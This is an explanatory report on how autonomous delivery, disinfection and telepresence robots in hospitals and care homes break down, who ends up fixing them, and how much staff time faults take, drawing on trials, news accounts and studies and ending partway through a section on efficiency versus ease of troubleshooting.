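# Explaining, diagnosing and correcting faults in autonomous service robots in hospitals and care homes

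## Service robots in care settings and the people who deal with their faults

Service robots do useful tasks for people outside industrial production. In hospitals and care homes, they carry blood samples, medicines, meals and linen. They also disinfect empty rooms, patrol wards and connect patients at the bedside to remote doctors by video. Many are autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), which run on wheels, plan their own routes and steer around obstacles without tracks or a driver.

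They also break down, get stuck and lose their way. When that happens the nearest person is usually a nurse, a porter, a patient or somebody's daughter on a visit, and hardly ever an engineer. What that person can find out, and what they can do about it, depends on the kind of robot, on the parts it needs in order to work, and on how much anybody has told them. (Surgical robots raise different problems, because a trained team stands around them the whole time.)

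### The robots

Delivery robots do some of the carrying that hospital staff used to do on foot. Clara Quakenbush, a medical assistant at a cancer centre in Indiana, used to make 10 to 15 trips a day with specimens (PYMNTS, *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*, 2026). Her employer, Hancock Health, has since extended its specimen robots to an outpatient facility. Other robots carry bulkier loads, and the lift maker Schindler has refitted a Swiss hospital so that they can more easily move laundry, food, medical equipment and waste (Quirke, *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots*, 2026).

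Disinfection robots work alone. In the procedure described in *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare* (Ait Ameur, Yang and Zhang, 2026), staff clean the room by hand, then clear and seal it, and someone starts the robot remotely. The robot shines ultraviolet (UV-C) light for 20 to 25 minutes, with nobody in the room to notice if it stops partway through.

In *Co-designing Explainable Robots*, Gebellí, Ros and colleagues worked with the staff of a geriatric unit on a patrol robot that checks rooms and sends an alarm to the nurses' phones when it detects a patient on the floor. The researchers were still driving the prototype by hand to imitate the finished behaviour. They also tried it for video calls between staff and patients, which is what telepresence robots are for. These have a screen and camera on wheels that let someone elsewhere see, speak and move around. Companion robots offer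 conversation or just company, often to older people, and a patient may be alone with one when it stops responding.

The number of service robots working in care settings is hard to establish. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots worldwide in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). But the count comes from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the release does not separate robots sold to hospitals from those sold to warehouses.

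Most figures on robots working near hospital wards come from the people selling or sponsoring them. The Robot Report wrote in August 2026 that Diligent Robotics had put Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm, into more than 25 US hospitals. Moxi had reportedly made over 1.25 million deliveries by 2025, a figure repeated in *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* (Mukherjee, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). The paper warns that published evidence on autonomous mobile robots in clinical laboratories is sparse and often comes from pilots or vendors.

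Six robots in two Moscow hospitals made over 4,500 deliveries in three months, 2,851 of them laboratory runs, according to Агентство «Москва», in *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы*. A deputy mayor credited them with saving staff nearly 3,000 hours, which works out to almost 40 minutes per delivery. The robots drove only about 450 metres per delivery, a distance that takes some seven minutes to walk, so the hours must include a lot of work other than walking.

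### What a delivery depends on

*Design and Performance Evaluation of a Modular Mobile Robot* (Dei, Gandah and colleagues, 2026) describes HOSBOT, an autonomous mobile robot for hospital deliveries, in enough detail to follow a delivery through its parts. The robot slides under a cart of lockable boxes, lifts the cart slightly and drives off with it.

The robot first needs a map. Its laser scanner records the walls, software turns the readings into a flat floor plan, and engineers correct the plan by hand and mark areas the robot must not enter. The software then estimates where the robot is on the map. It keeps many possible positions, scores each by how well it fits the current sensor readings, and drops the poor ones. Wheel rotation and a motion sensor help it track the robot's position between readings. When all this works, the estimate is accurate to within a few centimetres.

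The laser scanner sweeps a single horizontal plane, so it can detect the legs of a table but miss the top. A depth camera detects the raised objects. Once the obstacles are mapped, one planner plots a route to the destination and another keeps adjusting the path around nearby obstacles. Both keep a margin around obstacles, 0.5 metres for the overall route and 0.8 metres for the area near the robot. The overall route takes a person or trolley into account only after they have stayed still for a set time, so that people walking past don't trigger a new route.

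Fleet software assigns each job to a suitable robot based on distance, battery charge and the demands of the task, and sends a robot to its charger when its battery falls to around 10%. When a nurse taps a command on the tablet, it travels to the robot through a server, over the hospital's network. A robot with no mechanical fault can therefore stand idle because the wireless signal is poor in one corner of a corridor.

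Robots can also run into trouble at lifts and doors. A typical lift-connected robot stops at a waiting point and sends a request over the network to the lift's controller. The controller sends a car and signals that the doors are open; the robot checks that there is room, drives in, requests its floor and switches to that floor's map on the way out. Each of those exchanges can fail. Dei and colleagues told staff at the University Medical Center Utrecht that HOSBOT could use the lifts if it had a WiFi connection and a link to the lift control system, but they left that out of the trial for practical reasons. Relay, a commercial delivery robot, does connect to lifts, as Mukherjee and colleagues note. Diligent says that hospitals can deploy its newest model, Moxi 2.0, without changing their infrastructure. Badge-controlled doors pose much the same problem, because either the access system has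 to accept a request from the robot or somebody has to open the door.

A lift company, a hospital IT department, a security office and a robot vendor may each own one part of this route, and perhaps none of them sees all of it.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A **fault** is the underlying cause of a problem, such as a dirty sensor, a software bug or a lift controller that does not respond. An **error** is an incorrect internal state that the fault produces, such as a mistaken estimate of the robot's position. A **failure** is a departure from expected service that people can observe.

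Suppose a cleaner wipes the robot down and leaves a smear on the scanner's window. The smear is the fault. It distorts the distance readings so that they best fit the wrong part of the map, which puts the robot's position estimate two metres further down the corridor than the robot really is. This wrong estimate is the error. The robot then turns to go through a doorway, meets a wall and halts, and the laboratory does not get its sample. This is the failure, and nobody notices the problem until it happens. A failure in which the robot halts and needs a person before it can go on is a stoppage.

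Not every fault leads to a visible failure. In a trial in Madrid, HOSBOT's boxes detected all 100 of the radio-tagged items that users handled, but only 83 of the detections reached the central system in real time. For a while the central record of what was in the box was wrong, but the robot kept driving normally, so the error would not become visible until someone relied on the record.

The distinction between failure and fault matters because staff see the failure, while a lasting repair has to correct the fault. Pushing the robot back to the middle of the corridor deals with the halt but doesn't remove the smear that caused it.

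It also matters whether a bystander can see the cause of a fault. External causes are visible in the corridor, such as a parked bed, a crowd or a closed fire door. Internal causes, such as a software bug or a wrong position estimate, are hidden. A dead network connection or a lift controller that does not respond also counts as internal, even though it is outside the robot, because a bystander cannot see it.

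HOSBOT's trials produced both. In Łódź, 2 of 17 runs failed when the route planning broke down in front of an obstacle. In Utrecht the robot completed all 15 of its runs, but in two of them communication with the server failed and somebody had to type the commands into a terminal. A passing nurse could have spotted the obstacle in Łódź. In Utrecht there was nothing to spot, and a nurse would hardly have had the terminal. (These are small numbers from supervised trials; failures in everyday service are another matter.)

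But the distinction between the two is less clear than it looks. In Łódź, people could see the obstacle but not that the planner was unable to get round it. The planner also keeps a margin around everything it detects, so a gap that looks wide enough to a porter may be too narrow for the robot.

### Transparency and explainability

A bystander who cannot see the cause of a fault has to learn it from the robot or from someone who knows the robot. Gebellí and colleagues distinguish transparency, where the robot discloses what it is doing or has decided, from explainability, where it answers how and why questions in terms the user understands.

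HOSBOT's lights are an example of transparency. Steady blue means a system error, and steady red means that someone has pressed the emergency stop. A nurse who has learned the colours knows the robot's state, but the blue light does not show whether to clear the corridor, call IT or carry the sample by hand.

Gebellí and colleagues considered a false alarm in which the patrol robot in the geriatric unit reports a fallen patient who is actually sitting in a chair. An alarm alone would make a nurse rush to the patient. To explain the alarm, their design shows the camera image, marks the part that triggered it, states the reason (person on floor) and gives a rough confidence level as a colour. Nurses who tried the prototype confirmed that the image helped them decide whether to act on the alarm or dismiss it. They also asked for the location to be unmistakable, which is just as urgent.

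Definitions of explainability vary. The IEEE's transparency standard for autonomous systems, P7001, treats it as transparency for non-experts. For faults, distinguishing what went wrong from why is more useful, because the right remedy usually depends on the cause. The distinction also helps avoid the common mistake of treating disclosure as explanation, as when a screen full of error codes gives a visitor plenty of information but no explanation they can understand.

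### Who finds the robot, and what they can do

Delivery robots and hospital staff mostly do separate jobs in the same corridors. Ait Ameur and colleagues class this as cooperation, as distinct from collaboration on a single task. Whoever finds a stopped robot has therefore usually been busy with other work and has not been watching it.

A **nurse** often knows best how urgent the cargo is. She can look for an obstruction, press the emergency stop, call for help and, with the right login, open the box. A **porter** knows the routes and lifts, and can move a bed or push a cart. HOSBOT's cart has its own wheels, so staff can move it without the robot. A **patient** may be able to do very little. In the geriatric unit, staff discovered only by trying deliveries that most patients could not reach the robot to take an item from it, so a message asking them to press a button on it would have been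 useless. A **relative** may be fit, but can do little more than move a chair or fetch a nurse, having no login, no training and no idea whether touching the robot is allowed.

The **hospital engineer**, from facilities, IT or medical equipment, can check the network, the doors and the lift, but often not the robot's own software. The vendor's **remote operator** has access to the robot's data, can sometimes restart or steer it, and may find an internal cause in minutes. But the operator cannot move a bed out of the robot's way, and loses contact with the robot if the network fails. Renting probably makes hospitals rely more on the remote operator. The federation calls robots-as-a-service the dominant business model in the United States, and PYMNTS reports that Serve Robotics, which now owns Diligent, expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital running Moxi.

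Managers seldom deal with a stopped robot themselves, but they help decide what it will explain. In the geriatric unit, managers were interested in explanations after the event so that they could trace incidents, while the nurses preferred a robot that performed better.

Time is the nurses' main constraint. In Utrecht, people took 1 minute 40 seconds on average to complete a delivery task that took HOSBOT 2 minutes 51 seconds. Someone who can make the delivery in under two minutes has little reason to spend five working out what is wrong with the robot, even if doing so would spare the next person the same trouble.

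Infection control further limits how staff can deal with a fault. A nurse in gloves and a gown outside an isolation room cannot tap a shared touchscreen and go straight back to the patient. Dei and colleagues fitted a robot in Łódź with a contactless sensor so that staff could call it without touching anything, but staff still have to touch the robot to open a box or press a stop button. If a disinfection robot develops a fault, nobody should enter the sealed room to investigate until they are certain the lamp is off.

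Training varies widely. The 25 people who tried HOSBOT in Madrid had never used it before and got a brief introduction. They rated its usability at 70.6 out of 100, which is decent for ordinary use but is not evidence that they could have dealt with a fault. The Moscow project trained staff, set up permanent technical support and is now simplifying the login, its manager told Агентство «Москва» in *Роботы-доставщики помогают московским врачам уделять больше времени пациентам*. Even so, hospitals run day and night with agency nurses, students and new starters, so the staff on duty when a fault occurs may well not have attended the training.

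### A robot outside a lift

The following example involves most of these difficulties. A delivery robot is taking a blood sample from a ward to the laboratory on another floor. The sample is in a locked box, and a doctor is waiting for the result. The robot is standing still in front of the closed lift doors when a nurse on her way to a patient sees it.

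## What goes wrong in practice and how much staff time it takes

A robot stopped outside a lift may be waiting for the lift to arrive, or it may have lost its connection to the lift controller or its position on the map. A hospital that has run robots for a year ought to know which of these happens most often and how many minutes a nurse usually loses to it, but published accounts rarely give such figures. The evidence comes from news reports, interviews, a few trials and observations on wards.

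To build an inventory of faults from evidence like this, someone has to record the same things about each incident: what people saw, what caused it, who fixed it, how long each person spent on it, and what happened to the patient or cargo in the meantime. What people saw and what caused it need separate entries, because a stopped robot looks much the same whatever the cause. The total staff time a fault takes is the number of times it occurs multiplied by the staff time it takes each time. Time an employee spends walking beside the robot also counts, even on days when nothing goes wrong. Someone also has to count the successful deliveries, because the number of stoppages alone doesn't show how often the robot fails.

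### The Moxi robots at MultiCare

The most detailed public account of a delivery robot failing in a hospital is about MultiCare, a 13-hospital system in Washington State that at one point had 14 Moxi robots in five hospitals. Good Samaritan in Puyallup, one of the five, introduced Moxi in the summer of 2023 to carry blood, supplies and medicines. In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse there, said the robot often got lost in the corridors. It called for help when it reached the lift buttons, and went back and forth in front of the doors because it could not determine which lift to take. If something blocked its charging place, it spun in circles. Eventually, she said, it needed a handler to go around with it.

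Moxi also got lost between floors, so Lapkin and her colleagues would not give it blood samples. They feared that the blood would reach the laboratory too late to use and that they would have to repeat the tests, which delays care for critically ill patients.

At Tacoma General, another MultiCare hospital, a nurse recalled that Moxi had got into a lift after a colleague and wedged her into a corner. The colleague had to ride up to the robot's floor, let it out and come back down. The robot presumably completed its trip, so a record of stoppages would not have included the incident.

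Good Samaritan gave up the robot in July 2024, and Tacoma General did so in August 2025. Managers at Tacoma General emailed staff that "utilization of the robots was not extensive". By then the nurses who spoke to Proof News had almost completely stopped using it, and one at Good Samaritan said they had mostly used it to send sweets to other floors.

Andrea Thomaz, the chief executive of Diligent Robotics, which makes Moxi, replied that MultiCare had been an important early partner and had helped the company "refine elevator integration". She said Diligent had kept engineers on site for an extended period to learn quickly from real hospital conditions. MultiCare's spokesman, Scott Thompson, said the hospitals had learned a lot about what worked well and what needed adjusting. Thomaz more or less conceded the trouble with the lifts, and Thompson did not dispute it.

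However, this account comes from four nurses, two of whom withheld their names. They had grievances beyond the robot, which arrived during contract negotiations in which nurses were asking for more staff to cover their breaks. Their union later published a mock obituary of Moxi that called for investment in safe staffing. The hospitals also already had pneumatic tubes between floors, so nurses might have made little use of even a reliable robot. Thomaz said the tubes suit small, urgent items, while Moxi carries bulkier loads and makes several stops. Nobody has published how many deliveries the 14 robots attempted, how many failed, or how many hours the handler worked.

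It is also hard to tell how typical MultiCare was. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi. Five said they were still running it and the others did not reply. Stephanie Jesso, an engineer at Binghamton University, found 19 Reddit users who described direct experience of Moxi, all of it bad, but people with a robot that works have little reason to post about it.

### Lost robots and locked doors elsewhere

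A second Moxi deployment had similar trouble. Staff at ChristianaCare, a health system in Delaware, told Guo and Shi that when the robot lost track of its position, it could turn on the spot repeatedly until engineers came to rescue it (*Autonomous Wheelchairs Deployment in Healthcare Facilities*, 2026). This is again hearsay, but it comes from staff at a different hospital system who had no part in MultiCare's labour dispute. ChristianaCare's plan for the robot included a dedicated "clinical robot associate", so human help was part of the design from the start.

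The two accounts also show why a fault's sign and cause need separate entries. The robot at Good Samaritan spun because of an obstruction at its charger that anyone could have cleared. The one at ChristianaCare spun because it could not determine its location, and fixing that required an engineer.

Guo and Shi write mainly about self-driving wheelchairs, which they say fail in a few recurrent ways in health facilities. The chair stalls at a door that needs a badge, or cannot call a lift. In a crowded corridor, it is unclear who should give way. On long indoor routes, the chair's estimate of its position gets worse, and a caregiver has to reset it. These faults are much like those of a delivery robot, but a wheelchair carries a patient, who may be unable to get up and walk away when it stops. Guo and Shi don't say how often these faults occur. They offer the list as a summary of the field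 while setting out what future wheelchairs need.

Doors were also a problem at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, where Valner, Masnavi and colleagues (2022) had a robot carry blood samples from an intensive care unit to the laboratory, as described in *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments*. The route had two automatic doors. One opened with a key card and the other when someone waved a hand near a sensor, and neither had a central system that the robot could contact. The team built small motorised devices that swiped a card at one door and waved a sheet of plastic at the other. The devices let the robot deliver the samples, but they ran out of power, and leaving a working key card attached to a wall was a security risk.

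The team also found that maps of large areas came out skewed and sometimes showed an obstacle in the middle of an empty hallway, which could make the robot behave oddly for no reason a passer-by could see. Mobile coverage had dead zones. When a narrow corridor filled with people, the robot should have waited somewhere out of the way, but the fleet software could not make it do so.

### Sixty-two hours of troubleshooting

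The clearest figure for staff time comes from patients' homes. In *Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, Broadbent, Garrett and colleagues (2018) recruited 60 people leaving an Auckland hospital after treatment for this disease, which narrows the airways. They randomly assigned 30 to have a robot at home for four months and 30 to ordinary care. The robot reminded patients to take their medicines and do their exercises, and it measured their oxygen levels and breathing once a week. Both groups had inhalers that recorded each use.

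The researchers delivered 27 robots, and half of them had technical problems. Network connections dropped, touchscreens stopped working and hard disks failed. The oxygen sensors sometimes came unplugged or had software problems. Patients who had a problem phoned one of two part-time physiotherapists, who usually solved it over the phone, although a few cases needed a home visit. If the hardware had failed, the team replaced the robot.

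The physiotherapists logged 62 hours of troubleshooting, which is about 2 hours 20 minutes for each robot delivered, or roughly 35 minutes per robot per month. They spent less time, 49 hours, contacting patients about medical problems that the monitoring had detected.

The 62 hours include time spent on some inhaler problems, so the figure is a little too high for the robots alone. But it leaves out the time engineers spent preparing, repairing and replacing the robots, as well as any problems that patients didn't report. Patients in the control group hardly ever phoned about their inhalers, even when they were having trouble with them, and some patients with a robot may not have reported problems either.

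Technical failures made patients think worse of the robots in every case, according to Broadbent and colleagues, but most patients tolerated them. Of the 25 patients interviewed at the end, 19 liked having the robot. The other six said they did not want the bother of managing it, and most of them also felt they did not need it. The paper does not give separate figures for patients whose robots failed, so it is impossible to say how much of the dislike came from faults.

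Patients with a robot took 48.5% of their prescribed doses from long-acting inhalers, compared with 29.5% in the control group, but there was no statistically significant reduction in the days they spent in hospital. The team has since written software that keeps the robot working when the network drops out, which should remove one common reason for phoning.

People can have a better impression of a robot after a short encounter than after living with it for months. *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Singapore in which 67 hospital patients tried Florence, a robot that finds patients by face recognition, takes vital signs and delivers medicines. Half of the patients surveyed reported long waits because the robot made navigation errors or failed to detect their faces. The finger sensor did not fit for 60% of patients, partly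 because they had trouble leaning far enough forward to reach it. Even so, 80% said the experience was positive. They had used the robot only once, in a trial run by research assistants, and did not have to rely on it afterwards.

### Flat batteries, weak Wi-Fi and weekends

Some of the most common problems are mundane. Ren, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, interviewed 22 staff at a hospital and four care homes in British Columbia about telepresence robots. The study shows what it takes to keep a robot ready for use, but it reveals little about navigation software because families drove the robots from home to visit relatives with dementia.

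Unreliable Wi-Fi was one of the biggest complaints. The connection was good in one room and intermittent in the next, and calls dropped. Staff found it quicker to carry a robot to the next resident than to reconnect it, although it weighed over 7 kilograms and two of the women said it was too heavy.

Charging also caused problems. Families struggled to steer the robot back onto its dock, and in cramped shared rooms passing staff and residents knocked it off the dock. Either way, the battery was flat when the next relative called, and a member of staff had to fix the problem.

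Whether anyone on duty knew how to do this depended on the day, because each site relied on one or two enthusiasts. A supervisor at one care home said that she and a colleague checked the robots when they were at work, but that at weekends and after hours the remaining staff would probably not know what to do. A program assistant at another home guessed that 80% of the staff there did not know how the robot worked. One manager asked for a central number to call, so that staff would not have to look for whoever usually dealt with the robot.

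At one care home, the life enrichment coordinator got the robot written into residents' care plans, which made charging it someone's job. She said she never had a problem with an uncharged robot after that.

When everything worked, the robot took very little staff time. A rehabilitation assistant at the hospital said it took 30 seconds in the morning, and several staff said it saved them work because they no longer had to set up calls on a tablet. However, the researchers chose participants who were already involved with the robot, and two of the paper's authors had championed it at the sites.

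Hospitals have similar trouble with all kinds of equipment. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), an engineer watched nurses at work in a large New England hospital for 53 hours over 16 sessions, in emergency, intensive care, surgical recovery and general wards. The research team listed 78 barriers to using robots and grouped them into 20 themes. The engineer saw few robots in use, so most of the list is a forecast based on how nurses worked with scanners, monitors and supply cupboards.

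The forecast is believable. The floors had spills on them, and a full rubbish bag once stood in a doorway. Several alarms often sounded at once, and their loudness did not always match their urgency, so a robot that relies on a beep might not get staff's attention. Wi-Fi did not reach the corners of the emergency department. The department kept a cabinet of paper forms for when the computers were unusable, and a ward would need a similar backup plan for its robots. Equipment often broke, and staff often lacked the training and support to fix it.

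No one was fully responsible for the shared equipment. The emergency department spent $23,000 on tethering cables together so that nurses would stop taking them. Within about two weeks, many had been cut loose with surgical shears. A nurse educator explained that nurses put their own patient first, even at the expense of other nurses. Similarly, if a robot stops in a corridor shared by three wards, each ward is likely to leave it for another to deal with.

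### One robot on two kinds of ward

How much trouble a robot causes also depends on the ward it visits. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied a hospital where the same kind of autonomous delivery robot served medical wards and post-partum wards, which care for mothers after birth. Post-partum staff worked the robot into their routine, but staff resisted it on the medical wards, where interruptions were harder to tolerate and clutter got in the robot's way.

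In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the study, Boinot adds that the post-partum staff faced fewer critical situations, did less multitasking and always had a maintenance worker there to load the linen. The 2008 robot is out of date, but medical wards are still cluttered and their nurses still cannot stop for a robot. A hospital that averages robot stoppages across all its wards will miss the differences between them and may send its next robot to an unsuitable ward.

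The wider research literature supports this. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies of how hospital staff work with robots, including surgical robots. It sorted the obstacles into seven groups, six of which concerned how the hospital organises its work. At a Norwegian hospital, for example, somebody had given a robot priority in using a lift, and it took control while a nurse was inside with a patient from the recovery room. The lift let them out in the basement, where they had to wait until the robot had finished, although neither the lift nor the robot was broken.

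The review is less useful for estimating how often robots fail. It lists malfunctions and outages as a source of frustration in three studies, one about a robot at an Austrian care hospital, one about machines that help patients to move, and one that is itself a review. Five studies mention extra work or more frequent errors, but one of these reports nurses' views on robots they might use in future. An employee at a Danish hospital described the effect of unreliability: "If I want something done, I will do it myself." Other studies in the review, including surveys of Taiwanese nurses, are favourable to robots.

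### Deployments that worked

Some hospitals have had better results. Li, Liu and Gao (*Scientific Reports*, 2026) compared ten delivery robots with manual delivery of drugs and specimens at a large Chinese hospital over six months. The robots cut delivery times by 32 to 36% and delivered every item intact. The comparison with manual delivery makes the study's design much stronger than that of a pilot without a comparison group.

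The ten robots made 7.3 times more trips than 19 human workers, or roughly 14 times as many trips per robot as per worker. Faster deliveries explain only part of this difference, because a robot that takes a third less time per delivery can make only about one and a half times as many in an hour. The robots may also have worked longer hours or carried smaller loads, or the workers may have had other duties. The abstract reports time, accuracy, satisfaction and cost, but gives no figure for stoppages or for the staff who looked after the robots.

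The University of Maryland Medical Center's pharmacy began using TUG robots, self-driving carts made by Aethon, in the early 2000s and eventually had eight. By the hospital's own figure, reported in the trade magazine HealthLeaders, they cut the time between the pharmacy receiving an order and the drug reaching the ward by 60%. *Use of pharmacy delivery robots in intensive care units* (Summerfield, Seagull and colleagues, 2011) evaluated the programme. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems* cites that paper for faster delivery. Rasmussen and colleagues list it among the studies in which robots added work or errors and staff found them unreliable, but also among those in which staff tolerated the inconvenience because the robots were useful.

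These findings can all be true, because a robot can deliver drugs sooner on average and still make work for the people receiving them. Teng, Ding and See (2022), in *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, reviewed 33 studies and concluded that robots for dispensing and delivering drugs made hospitals more efficient and saved money, but that every kind of robot had hidden costs. However, only two of the 33 studies were about drugs, and only Summerfield and colleagues' study was about delivery.

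*Determining the feasibility of robotic courier medication delivery in a hospital setting* (Kirschling, Rough and Ludwig, 2009) describes a smaller pilot of delivery robots on two units of a 471-bed hospital. Rasmussen and colleagues also count it among the studies that found extra work or errors. Other favourable figures rely on weak comparisons. In one pilot, Moxi delivered medicines four times faster than people did, but the figure for people came from staff's memory.

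### Counting stoppages

None of these sources gives a stoppage rate for a robot in everyday hospital service. Calculating one requires the number of stoppages and the number of attempted deliveries, but manufacturers usually publish the number of completed deliveries instead. Diligent's delivery total and its 100,000 autonomous lift rides show that Moxi can do the job, but not how often somebody had to help.

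Studies that measure robot delivery seldom measure stoppages. *Optimization of Medication Delivery Robot Use Using Lean Methodology*, a study of four robots at a Veterans Affairs hospital in Texas, was designed to measure delivery time, missing doses and savings. There are also few mature deployments to study. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* (Ohneberg, Stöbich et al., 2023) classified 45 entries on nursing robots by stage of development. Only 7 were in practical use, and the rest were still in development or testing.

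Small trials provide counts of both failures and runs, but they leave a wide margin of error. HOSBOT failed in 2 of 17 runs in Łódź, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 36% (the 95% confidence interval). To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 delivery in 100 ends in a stoppage, a hospital would need to see about 300 consecutive deliveries without a stoppage, assuming deliveries are independent. A busy robot could make that many deliveries in a few weeks, so a hospital could do this count itself.

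It would have to account for two distortions. Staff who distrust a robot stop giving it difficult or urgent jobs, as the nurses at Good Samaritan did with blood, so the stoppage rate falls even though the robot has become less useful. A handler can also prevent stoppages by nudging the robot along, so each nudge has to count as an intervention. Guo and Shi recommend recording, over several weeks, how often people intervene, how long the robot takes to get going again and how much maintenance it needs.

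### An inventory of faults

The table lists the faults in these accounts in the first column and their causes in the third. Field reports seldom record who made the repair, so the fourth column is based largely on what each person has access to. A hospital could add columns for how often each fault occurs per 1,000 deliveries and how many minutes of staff time each occurrence takes.

| Fault | Visible sign | Likely cause | Who can fix it | Consequence for care | Reported by |
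|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cannot call or choose a lift | Waits at the lift doors or goes back and forth in front of them | Lift has no link for robots, or the link fails | Lift company, IT and vendor; a porter can take the load meanwhile | Blood may arrive too late to test | Proof News; Guo and Shi |
| Robot cannot open a door | Stands at a closed door | Door needs a badge, or the robot's door opener has no power | Anyone with a badge for now; security and facilities for good | Samples or a patient wait at the door | Valner and colleagues; Guo and Shi |
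| Wrong position estimate | Turns on the spot or takes a wrong route | Long route, changed layout or a mistake in the map | Vendor's engineer or remote operator | Delivery is late or goes astray | Guo and Shi; Valner and colleagues |
| Robot cannot charge | Spins near its charger, or is dead when someone needs it | Object in the charging place, or robot knocked off its dock | Anyone on the ward | Next delivery or family call cannot start | Proof News; Ren and colleagues |
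| Lost network connection | Call drops or the robot ignores commands | Weak Wi-Fi or a dead zone | IT; staff can move a light robot to a better spot | Visits break off; health readings may not reach staff | Ren and colleagues; Broadbent and colleagues |
| Blocked route | Stops among people, beds or trolleys | Crowding or clutter, with no rule about who gives way | Anyone who can clear the way | Robot and staff hold each other up | Mutlu and Forlizzi; Valner and colleagues |
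| Unsuitable lift priority | Lift takes its passengers to the robot's floor | Someone set the lift to serve the robot first | Facilities and the lift company | A patient in transit ends up on the wrong floor | Rasmussen and colleagues |
| Failed touchscreen or hard disk | Screen is blank or does not respond | Worn or defective part | Vendor or engineer, usually by swapping the robot | Patient gets no reminders until the new robot comes | Broadbent and colleagues |
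| Sensor has no connection | Oxygen reading is missing | Plug has come out, or a driver has failed | Patient, with help over the phone; otherwise an engineer | A weekly check is missed | Broadbent and colleagues |
| Robot does not recognise the patient | Long wait at the bedside | Face detection fails | Nurse can do the task by hand; vendor has to improve the software | Medicine or vital signs are late | Lim and colleagues |

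## Weighing efficiency against ease of troubleshooting

A hospital may have to choose between a delivery robot that saves more work when it runs properly and one that staff can more easily get working again after a fault. Researchers in Taiwan asked nurses a version of this question and concluded that efficiency matters more. That is reasonable advice for the hospital they studied but much weaker as a general rule, mainly because those nurses had a repair team and many hospitals have no one to do repairs.

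Efficiency here means the time and energy staff save because a robot does part of their work. It has to be weighed against troubleshooting effort, the time and energy they spend finding and fixing the robot's problems. The robot's speed is a separate matter. A robot that takes ten minutes to cross a building still saves a porter the whole walk, provided nobody has to go with it or wait for it.

### Why the two can conflict

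Most ways of saving staff more work make the robot depend on more things. Suppose a delivery depends on ten things, including the map, scanner, network, lift and doors, and each works 99% of the time. If they fail independently, about 90% of deliveries succeed. With five more equally reliable dependencies, the figure drops to 86%. Real components don't fail independently, since a network failure can disable both the lift link and the nurse's tablet, but adding dependencies still creates more ways for a delivery to fail and more possible causes for whoever finds the robot to rule out.

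A faster robot also needs more clear floor ahead of it, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A robot that decelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop from 0.5 metres per second, but a full metre to stop from 1 metre per second. In a crowded corridor, it will often lack that space and have to slow down or halt.

Connecting a robot to the lifts saves a little time on each trip but makes stoppages harder to resolve. If the robot relies on a passer-by to press the button, that person loses a few seconds, but when the lift is out of order anyone can see why the robot is waiting. A robot that calls the lift itself saves those seconds, but when its link to the lift fails, the repair may involve the lift company, the IT department and the robot's vendor.

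But integration can also prevent stoppages. *hospOS* (Schmidt, Greiler and colleagues), which proposes a platform for managing hospital robots, lists poor interoperability among the obstacles to using robots in patient care. At the hospital in Tartu, a proper link to the doors would have saved work and made the card-swiping devices unnecessary.

Many other improvements involve no conflict. A more reliable battery saves time in both operation and troubleshooting. Parts that a porter can swap, and carts that can be pushed by hand when the robot underneath fails, make failures easier to deal with without necessarily slowing a working robot. The two aims compete mainly for money and engineering time. For example, a manufacturer might spend a year teaching its robot to open drawers instead of making it easier to repair.

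### The case for putting efficiency first

*High efficiency or easy troubleshooting?* (2025), published in *Decision Support Systems*, makes the most direct case for efficiency. The researchers surveyed 331 operating room nurses, in two waves, about autonomous mobile robots that carried heavy equipment and materials to and from the operating rooms. They compared how effort saving and reduced troubleshooting effort influenced three outcomes: how well nurses thought the robot performed, patient care, and the nurses' own health.

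The study draws on conservation of resources theory, which the psychologist Stevan Hobfoll proposed in 1989. The theory holds that people try to gain and protect things they value, including time and energy, and become stressed when they lose them or might lose them. A robot saves nurses time and energy when it works but takes up both when it fails. Hobfoll also held that losing a resource affects people more than gaining the same amount. From that principle alone, one would have expected ease of troubleshooting to matter more to the nurses than the effort the robot saved them.

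In the survey, by contrast, effort saving outweighed reduced troubleshooting effort by 39% to 77% across the three outcomes. The researchers based their advice to robot makers and hospitals on this result.

The abstract does not define these percentages. Most likely they state how much more strongly perceived performance was linked to effort saving than to reduced troubleshooting. For example, if a one-step improvement in troubleshooting went with a rise of 0.20 in perceived performance, a lead of 39% would mean a rise of about 0.28 for the same step in effort saving, and a lead of 77% would mean about 0.35. The percentages do not show whether either effect was large enough to matter, since 0.028 is also about 39% more than 0.020. They also do not measure minutes saved, stoppages avoided or patients who recovered sooner, because the researchers collected only questionnaire answers.

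The percentages also don't fully support the advice, because they compare a step in efficiency with a step in ease of troubleshooting without accounting for what each would cost the manufacturer. If making the robot much easier to fix takes a better label and a spare key, while saving another minute per trip takes a new navigation system, making it easier to fix could be the better investment even though the effect is smaller.

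The study also found that troubleshooting effort lowered nurses' opinion of the robot's performance less when they had more professional experience. Perhaps experienced nurses knew whom to call, or were more forgiving because they had seen other equipment break. The finding is about their opinions and doesn't establish that they fixed the robot any faster. But an average over all nurses understates how much troubleshooting lowers newer nurses' opinion of the robot.

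### The same nurses in several papers

*Enhancing Nurse–Robot Engagement* (2023), an earlier paper, seems to support the same conclusion. It also reports on 331 operating room nurses who answered two surveys, in this case at a large medical centre in Taiwan. Of 358 eligible nurses, 344 answered the first survey in October and November 2019, and 331 of them answered the second between December 2019 and February 2020.

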